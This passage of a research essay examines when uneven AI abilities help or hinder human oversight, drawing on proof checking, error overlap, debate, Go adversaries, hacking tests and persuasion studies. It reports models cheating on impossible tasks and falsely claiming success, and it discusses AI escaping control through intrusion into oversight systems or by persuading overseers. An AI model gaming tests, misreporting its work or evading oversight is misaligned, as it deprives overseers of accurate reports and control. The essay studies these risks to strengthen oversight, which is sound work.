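One response is to stop treating tasks as a single sequence from easy to hard. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh argues that the tasks people can check are not always easier than those they can't. Designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as research on AI safety, but people have spent much longer on cryptography and may be better at judging the results. Ansh suggests training AI systems on hard tasks that people can check well, in the hope that what they learn will carry over to similar tasks that people can't check. But a system might recognise which tasks people can check and behave well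 only on those.

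## When does unevenness help a weaker overseer?

A weaker overseer can still do its job if oversight depends on abilities where the overseer does well or the AI system does badly. Checking work may take much less skill than producing it, the overseer may know things that the system does not, or the system may have a blind spot. Developers can also try to weaken a dangerous ability. The evidence is strongest for checking, because small programs have confirmed proofs that hardly anyone understands.

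### Checking a proof that nobody understands

Multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than starting with 8,051 and finding those two factors. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply numbers hundreds of digits long in an instant, but may take years to factor the result. Someone who can only multiply can therefore check the work of a system that is far better at factoring.

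Mathematical proofs can work the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, told him that this proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

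Mathematicians can still trust the result because the proof comes with a version written for Lean, a proof-checking program. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do this because there are too many steps for a person. An AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 23 years to finish.

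The part of Lean that makes the final check is a small program that applies fixed rules. It could never have found either proof, yet it is more reliable than any mathematician at spotting an invalid step. A person with this program can check proofs by a system that is far better at mathematics than either of them.

But the program only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to confirm that this is the intended statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, the proof would be trivial, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number, and 1 is itself odd. Lean would accept this proof even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. A person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it to rule out such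 mistakes, and also check that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. This takes mathematical knowledge, but usually much less reading than checking the proof itself. Not all of OpenAI's 372 results came with a Lean version, so experts have to check the others by reading the proofs.

Most work also lacks an exact definition of success. Nobody has a formal statement of what makes a business strategy wise or a test of an AI system useful. Even in programming, a claim can be easy to check when its opposite is hard to check. Someone can prove that a program has a security flaw by providing an input that triggers it, but it is much harder to check the claim that a program has no flaws. An overseer is therefore in a better position when the system has to produce something checkable than when the overseer has to find whatever the system may have hidden.

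### Different knowledge, different mistakes

Two agents with the same score may get different questions wrong, and each can then correct some of the other's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Their measure compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

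overlap = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer a third of the time, so they agree by chance on 65.3 percent of questions. An overlap of 0 means that they agree no more often than that. If they agree on 75 percent of questions, the overlap is 0.28, and if they agree on 90 percent, it is 0.71.

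An older measure, error consistency, looked only at whether each model was right or wrong, so it treated two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues count them as disagreement. They also use the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that give an answer 51 and 49 percent count as nearly the same, even though their top choices may differ.

They first used the measure to study AI judges. Nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tended to overlap more with the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent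 of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent. A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key has to go by its own answers, so it accepts mistakes it would also have made.

The second experiment looked at training. As in the work of Burns and colleagues, a small model labelled examples and a larger one learned from the labels. Goel and colleagues used 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, and the average results were:

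| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger student before this training | 75.1% |
| Smaller teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the student trained on correct answers got right | 89.2% |

The teacher was "weak" only in size. It had already trained on the task, so it started out better than its student. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. The correlation between overlap and gain was -0.85, or -0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. This may help explain why Burns and colleagues saw such different gains across tasks.

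Goel and colleagues then tried to separate what the student already knew from what it learned from the teacher. They first looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. The student trained on the teacher's labels answered 71.9 percent of these correctly, so it must have drawn on its earlier knowledge. On questions that the teacher got right but the student trained on correct answers got wrong, it scored 42.2 percent, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of those correct answers could be luck, because Burns and colleagues had turned these tasks into questions with two possible answers, and two students trained differently would disagree on some borderline questions anyway.

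The table also shows that the teacher could add little to a well-trained student. The student trained on correct answers got 13.7 percent of questions wrong. The teacher was right on about a fifth of those, or 2.9 percent of all questions. If their mistakes had been independent, the teacher would have been right on about four fifths of the questions the student got wrong. When the two disagreed, the student was right 78 percent of the time, so letting the teacher overrule the student at every disagreement would have made the results worse.

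### When combined judgement beats both sides

An overseer benefits from its own knowledge only if it knows when to overrule the system. Suppose a job has 90 text tasks and 10 that involve reading a picture.

| | Text tasks right | Picture tasks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 89 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 95 |
| Person | 70 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 80 |
| Person decides everything | 70 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 80 |
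| Person decides picture tasks only | 89 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 99 |

The person is much weaker overall but removes four of the system's five mistakes, because the system's mistakes are concentrated in a type of task that the person can recognise. If the same five mistakes were scattered unpredictably among the 100 tasks, the person would not know when to step in. Even large unevenness therefore helps the overseer little unless it is predictable.

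Some weaknesses of current models are predictable in this way. Most of the mistakes on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading pictures, and METR found that people still score philosophical arguments better than models do. People could sensibly check what is in the picture and leave long calculations to the model. This division needs regular updating, because once a model reads pictures better than the people checking it, those who keep overruling it will add mistakes instead of removing them.

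Different models' mistakes also overlap more as the models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues found this by dividing 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with models from other developers in the same group. The trend held after adjusting for chance agreement, and harder questions explained little of it. It was stronger among models with additional training to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. If the trend continues, replacing one AI overseer with another from a different company will help less and less, and shared errors will become a separate danger.

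These results come from multiple-choice questions, and all the models are from early 2025 or before. Goel and colleagues also note that they found only correlations and did not show that reducing overlap would improve oversight. To show that, someone would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how. Goel and colleagues did not measure overlap between models and people, though they cite a 2021 study in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

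### How can a novice judge between two experts?

An overseer that cannot check the work and has no relevant knowledge may still be able to compare two systems that disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman raised a similar problem about people when he asked how a novice can decide which of two experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two approaches, assessing the issue yourself and assessing the experts' reliability. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) takes the second approach and lists five cues a novice can use.

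| Cue | With human experts | With AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other cannot | Useful if the judge can check the disputed point, but fluency reveals nothing |
| Agreement | Other experts reach the same view partly independently | Weak if the models share training data and mistakes |
| Appraisals by other experts | Degrees, accreditation, reputation | Benchmarks and outside evaluations, which each cover only some abilities |
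| Interests | One expert has a reason to mislead and the other does not | Often no help, because both systems may have had similar training |
| Track record | Past answers that later proved right | The best cue where answers become known, because testing is cheap |

In *debate*, a form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner based on their arguments. Suppose one system presents a 1,000-step argument with one false step. A judge with time to check ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the other system points to the false step, the judge only has to check that step instead of searching for it.

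The judge must still be able to recognise the false step. Goldman separates *esoteric* statements, which only experts can assess, from *exoteric* ones, which novices can also assess. If the dispute comes down to an esoteric statement, the novice can only look at how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters can have both without knowing much. They are worse signs with language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

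A dishonest debater can also attack a true step that the judge finds confusing. Debate therefore favours the truth only if false claims are harder than true ones to defend to that judge. Engels and colleagues predicted that a judge 400 Elo points below the debaters would do barely better than guessing, so having a rival point out flaws may not make up for a judge's weakness.

Agreement can be misleading for a different reason. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers are no more evidence than the guru alone. He shows this with Bayes' rule, in which each new opinion multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

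(chance of that opinion if the claim is true) / (chance of that opinion if it is false),

where both chances take into account the opinions already heard. Suppose a novice starts with even odds, and that the first expert would endorse the claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. The expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, so the novice should now be 80 percent sure. The effect of a second endorsement depends on how independent it is:

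| Second expert | Multiplies the odds by | Novice's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable and independent | 4 | 94% |
| Agrees with the first 90% of the time if the claim is true, 60% if it is false | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always agrees with the first | 1 | 80% |

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that agreement without independence can sometimes be evidence. For example, if followers choose carefully whom to follow, a large following could be evidence that the leader is reliable. Copies of an AI model make no such choice, so Goldman's principle applies well to them. Agreement among ten copies is hardly stronger evidence than one copy's answer, and because of the overlap that Goel and colleagues found, agreement among ten models from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

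Looking at what human experts stand to gain can help a novice choose between them. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. But Guerrero asks in *Living with Ignorance* what happens if all the experts may be biased, or if the novice can't tell which ones are. The judge of two AI debaters often faces this problem. If training rewarded both debaters for winning the judge's approval, neither has a stronger reason than the other to be honest.

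Goldman thinks track records may be the best cue to expertise. His example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess the prediction now, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can recognise this without acquiring that knowledge.

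Track records are easier to build for AI systems than for people, because an overseer can give the same model thousands of questions and check the answers later. If a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 representative tasks, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. Unevenness limits how far that record applies to other tasks, since perfect results in mathematics are weak evidence of skill at reading pictures. The method also fails for questions whose answers never become clear to a novice, and for systems that behave well only when they recognise a test.

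### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

An overseer may also benefit from a blind spot that makes a stronger system beatable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained an adversary program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, yet lost to human amateurs.

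The adversary won by luring KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring and then capturing the whole group, not by playing well. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning was above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

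The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale can represent these results. On the Elo scale, the adversary's 97 percent win rate would place it about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would place it far below.

A person can also use the flaw. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost certainly beat anyone.

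But people did not find the flaw themselves. Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness. Training their adversary took almost 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary could query a copy of KataGo about any position. That copy never learned from its losses, the adversary could lose as often as it needed to, and every game had a clear winner.

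Developers can create similar conditions before releasing an AI system by keeping a fixed copy, training an adversary to make it misbehave in simulations, and using what the adversary finds. They cannot do this for a harm that nobody can simulate or score. An overseer may also be able to defeat a system without being able to judge its work. The expert who beat KataGo was still worse than KataGo at telling which of two ordinary moves was better.

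Once developers know about a blind spot, they may try to remove it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | Against attacks already known | Against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on positions from the attack | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% of games with limited search |
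| Replace the network with a different type, a vision transformer | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary with limited search | Lost 78% of games, even with extensive search |

A new adversary beat each defence, usually with another version of the ring. The versions looked only slightly different to people, who could easily defend against all of them, but what the programs learned about one did not carry over to the next. One adversary used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Changing the type of network did not solve the problem, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, where a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

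The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games against the second defence won only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Each round of attack in that experiment also took far more computing power than the defence, about 18 times as much overall. An overseer who relies on a known blind spot should therefore expect it to become harder to use, and may have to keep searching for new ones. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

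### Can developers hold down one ability?

Developers can try to create a weakness rather than look for one. An overseer has less to fear from a system that is good at research but bad at breaking into computers. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to let anyone download. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

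Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

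| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

With the security data left in, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. Removing the data took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Percentage scores understate differences near 100 percent, so odds may be a fairer measure. The removal more than halved the odds of solving a task, from 9.5 to 4.3, but the released model's odds were still more than eight times K3's odds of 0.5.

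The likely reason is that hacking and programming draw on many of the same skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does and write more code, and Moonshot wanted its model to do all of these well. In the terms used for animals, the two abilities share processes rather than being separate modules. Developers will probably find it easier to remove an ability that depends mostly on specialised facts than one that is largely general skills put to harmful use. By that reasoning, the ability to deceive an overseer would be hard to remove, because it uses the same understanding of people that makes a model helpful.

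Even a small reduction can matter when a system has to succeed several times in a row. If an attack required ten independent steps, each as hard as a task in Moonshot's test, the chance of completing it would be 37 percent without the cuts and 12 percent with them. But if the attacker could retry each step, much of that benefit would disappear.

The cuts also achieved Moonshot's more limited aim of not extending what freely available models could do. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, which it would have outscored without the cuts. But anyone who downloads a model can train it further, including on the material its developer left out.

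Developers can also leave an ability in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This kind of safeguard gives the overseer no weakness to rely on if the system stops cooperating, because it changes only what the system is willing to do. Removing training data does create such a weakness by limiting what the system can do, though in Moonshot's case the weakness was small.

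## When does unevenness make oversight harder?

A system that is worse than people at most things can still escape their control if it is far better at breaking into computers or persuading people. Unevenness also makes AI hard to judge, because people who see a system do one thing well tend to expect more of it on other tasks. Training a model may leave its overseers weakest on the work that is hardest to check, and an advantage they have over one model may disappear with the next. There is good evidence that models are now very strong at intrusion and persuasion, and that people often misjudge when to rely on AI. The claim that unevenness lets errors go undetected still rests mostly on argument.

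### Strength in the wrong place

If people's average lead over a system equals the standard deviation of that lead across abilities, the system has a 16 percent chance of being ahead on any particular ability. If being ahead on any one of three independent abilities is enough to defeat oversight, the system has a 40 percent chance of being able to. A perfectly even system with the same average would be behind on all three.

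Computer intrusion is one such ability. Overseers use permissions to limit what an AI system can reach and logs to see what it has done. A system that can break into the computers that run these controls may be able to get round them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest test of this ability that the institute, a government body, has built. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. Only eight months earlier, in April, a model had for the first time completed an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

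| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs could have a true success rate as low as 78 percent, but even that would be a large improvement over a model that never succeeded.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, but no login details. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have broken in from outside or avoided a security team. The institute still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because they show what the models did in one environment rather than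 the most they can do.

The extra access makes the test a poor guide to what outside attackers could do, but this matters less for oversight, because a company that uses an AI system for its own work usually gives it some internal access. Testing without safeguards is also reasonable if the worry is a system that has stopped cooperating. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because watching for suspicious behaviour and responding to it are a large part of an overseer's job.

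Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on a different set of tests, which use real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63 and 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

These models are still uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes miscounts mugs, but that doesn't help someone trying to keep it out of a network.

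### Persuading the overseer

A system that can persuade its overseer to approve its actions doesn't need to break into anything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and several groups of people, including elite debaters, could change minds about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they could earn up to £1,000 for being the most persuasive.

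| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 1,000 people from any of these groups would be more persuasive than AI without limits. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, that puts AI at least three standard deviations above each group's average.

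The last row suggests that AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to a similar speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An overseer can impose the same limits, but AI would still be about as persuasive as champion debaters, who moved opinions roughly twice as far as ordinary people did.

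Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Knowing more about the issue slightly reduced AI's lead over human persuaders, from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

AI had moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, but the shift was only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections, but less so for oversight, because an overseer's mistaken belief only has to last until they approve something. But these participants were discussing politics with a stranger and had no duty to check anything. The study shows that AI is very persuasive, but not that it could talk a trained reviewer into approving a dangerous action.

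Other studies support this. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found, in a survey experiment with 12,988 participants, that the average persuasive effect of models from 2025 was about 50 percent larger than that of humans. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that more capable models were generally more persuasive.

Persuasion therefore seems to rise with general capability, and hacking draws on the same skills as programming, so developers probably couldn't easily leave either out. Relative to people, though, a system can still be much better at persuasion or hacking than at other tasks, and an overseer has to deal with those abilities even if the system is unremarkable on average.

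### Trust that spreads from one task to another

People are used to judging other people, whose strengths and weaknesses follow a familiar pattern. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which participants saw how a person or a language model did on one task, then predicted how the same person or model would do on another. They predicted well for people but poorly for language models.

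Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people's trust in an AI system carries over from one task to the next. They had 240 people use a simulated system to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The system was 30 percent accurate on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. For each 10-point increase in people's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Someone who finished a task believing the system was 90 percent accurate would therefore start the next with an estimate about 18 points higher than someone who had finished believing it was 30 percent accurate.

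Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over from one task to another as a mistake, which seems too strict. AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so if you don't know which model you are using, good results on one task are some reason to expect good results on the next. But a user moving between grammar and reading pictures needs to know whether the model is equally good at both, and those correlations don't show that.

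Participants also corrected their beliefs too slowly. They saw the right answer after every question, but changed their estimates by only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. If ten answers should have halved the error in someone's estimate, the error would have fallen by only a quarter.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a silly mistake warns people that a system's abilities are unlike a person's. Each of the 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

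Average bids were 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference small enough to be chance. People responded only weakly to the number of mistakes. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake in ten to 21 cents after five. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, the value of the chance to use it would have fallen from 45 to 25 cents. Participants bid less than the tool was worth even when it was unreliable, so they were not too trusting overall, but they hardly distinguished a good tool from a bad one.

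### What happens without feedback

Overseers can learn whom to trust if they find out soon enough who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

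| Assistant's record | With feedback after each answer | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to ignore the bad assistant when they got feedback, but without feedback they followed it at least as often as the good one. In another experiment, people trusted AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time.

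Jones and colleagues also found little sign that true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, except when people were already very confident of their answer. This counts against debate as a method of oversight, which works only if the truth has some advantage. But participants in this study heard only one adviser, and an opponent who pointed out mistakes might have helped them.

Access to AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because a model trained mainly on text would usually get these wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 36 percent of the time without AI, but only 6 percent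 of the time when they could ask for its advice.

In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones raised the share correct with AI to 17 percent, still well below the 33 percent people achieved without AI under the same incentives. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model would get wrong, so these figures show what can happen when someone relies on a fluent system where it is weak, not how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. For an overseer, "I don't know" is often the right answer, because it means asking for another check before going ahead.

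### Errors that nobody detects

Overseers can get feedback most easily on tasks where training has already made AI strongest, because they can run the same automatic checks that developers used as rewards. Neither overseers nor developers have such a clear signal for work that needs judgement.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this argument to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many researchers hope that AI agents will do more and more of this work, with each generation of agents helping to check that the next is safe. The paper argues that this could produce convincing but false evidence of safety, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. In outline, the argument is:

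1. Nobody can directly measure how a powerful system would behave in every dangerous situation, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty in safe settings.
2. Deciding how much those tests reveal takes judgement, and people's judgement about this is unreliable in systematic ways.
3. Agents trained to win human approval will therefore learn to avoid the errors that people notice, but not the ones they miss.
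4. Elsewhere in science, later experiments often expose such errors. Here, the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

The third step means that AI research can improve while becoming harder to oversee. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers notice 60 of them. Training removes 90 percent of the errors they notice and none of the others, leaving 6 noticeable errors and 40 hidden ones. The total has fallen from 100 to 46, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from 40 percent to 87 percent. To the reviewers, the error rate appears to have fallen by 90 percent.

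The paper also warns about combining results that share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a new model is safe. If the studies are independent, they turn even odds into 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 percent risk that the model is unsafe. But suppose all ten use the same honesty test, and there is a 20 percent chance that the test has a flaw that makes an unsafe model look as good as a safe one. Together, the results then multiply the odds by only about 5, and the risk is 17 percent. Another hundred studies with the same test would hardly reduce it. A shared weakness is more likely when similar agents carry out all the studies, because their mistakes overlap.

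According to the paper, human alignment research also contains systematic errors, but AI's are likely to be harder to find because they may not resemble human ones, because agents can produce more work than anyone has time to review, and because some arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. The paper cites developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but with a real research problem, a false report of success might be mistaken for a breakthrough.

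No one has measured how many errors go undetected in alignment research done by AI, or whether there are more than in comparable human work. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, in which one of the top-scoring methods produced no clear gain in production training. People noticed this because they had a second test to run.

### How quickly evidence goes out of date

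An overseer who relies on a system's weakness needs to know how long that weakness will last. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on its small simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model soon became the first to complete both of the simulated networks the institute had at the time, so an overseer who had assumed the second network was beyond current models would have had to revise that assumption.

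Success at a long task can appear suddenly even when the underlying skills improve gradually. If a model has an independent 90 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 72 percent of the time. Counting completed steps gives an earlier warning. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed 16, so progress was visible before complete success became common.

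Overseers also have to keep their tests up to date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Zero Energy took five months to build, long enough for task length to more than double at that rate. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

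How fast an overseer's advantage disappears depends on its source. An overseer who is 200 Elo points better at spotting flaws than a system is at hiding them wins 76 percent of the time. If each new model gains 100 points and the overseer does not improve, that falls to 64 percent against the next model, 50 percent against the one after that and 36 percent against the third. A model's blind spots can disappear faster, because developers may fix them on purpose. But a program that checks formal proofs does not become less reliable when a better mathematician writes the proof, so evidence about the checker can remain valid for many generations of models. Evidence that human reviewers catch a model's mistakes may apply only to that model.

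### Does a missing ability keep AI dependent on people?

The optimistic view is that a system with uneven abilities needs people to fill its gaps, and those people can refuse. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) describes work as a chain of tasks that must all succeed. In a chain of four tasks, a system with a 95 percent chance of success at three and a 10 percent chance at the fourth completes the chain about 9 percent of the time. Making it perfect at the first three raises that only to 10 percent. On this view, even an AI with superhuman hacking or persuasion skills needs help to act on a large scale, as long as some other necessary ability remains weak.

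The same calculation shows how quickly this protection could end. If the system's chance of completing the fourth task rises from 10 to 90 percent, it completes the whole chain 77 percent of the time, even if its strongest abilities stay the same.

Coey also gives reasons why a weakness may not hold AI back for long. People have a financial incentive to reorganise work into chains of tasks that AI does well. A system that can tell when a person would do a task better can hand over just that task. Coey therefore considers a system's worst performance a misleading measure of danger. A very uneven system will be far beyond people at most things by the time its weakest ability reaches human level.

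An AI system's need for human help with an attack protects people only if the helpers know what they are helping with. Someone asked to solve one harmless-looking problem may not know what the answer is for, and a persuasive system could make the request sound reasonable. A helper could also be a criminal who wants the attack to succeed.

Experiments could show which view is closer to the truth, most directly by testing whole tasks instead of single abilities, with defenders who respond. According to Thesis9, the institute plans to test Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with some access already. If models often succeed from inside but rarely from outside, they are weak at getting in, and people can still guard that step. Researchers could then let a model ask people for help in a simulation and record how often they provide the missing step without realising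 what it is for. The optimistic view would gain support if people usually refused or reported the request, but if they usually helped, this weakness would offer little protection.

Researchers could also test whether unevenness misleads overseers by giving reviewers two systems with the same average accuracy, one with a human pattern of mistakes and one without. Anthis and colleagues suggest varying how easily people can learn the pattern of errors. Unevenness is helping reviewers if they soon learn where to look and catch more of the uneven system's mistakes, but it is making their job harder if they keep trusting the system where it is weak, even with feedback.

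To find out how many errors reviewers miss, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes giving them research problems whose answers are already known but which the AI has not seen, or work that experts can judge but the reviewers cannot. Repeating these tests on several generations of models would show whether the models' weaknesses persist. If a weakness lasts for years, people have time to build other defences, but it may disappear with the next release, before they finish testing the current model.

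## Can one number tell overseers when a system is beyond them?

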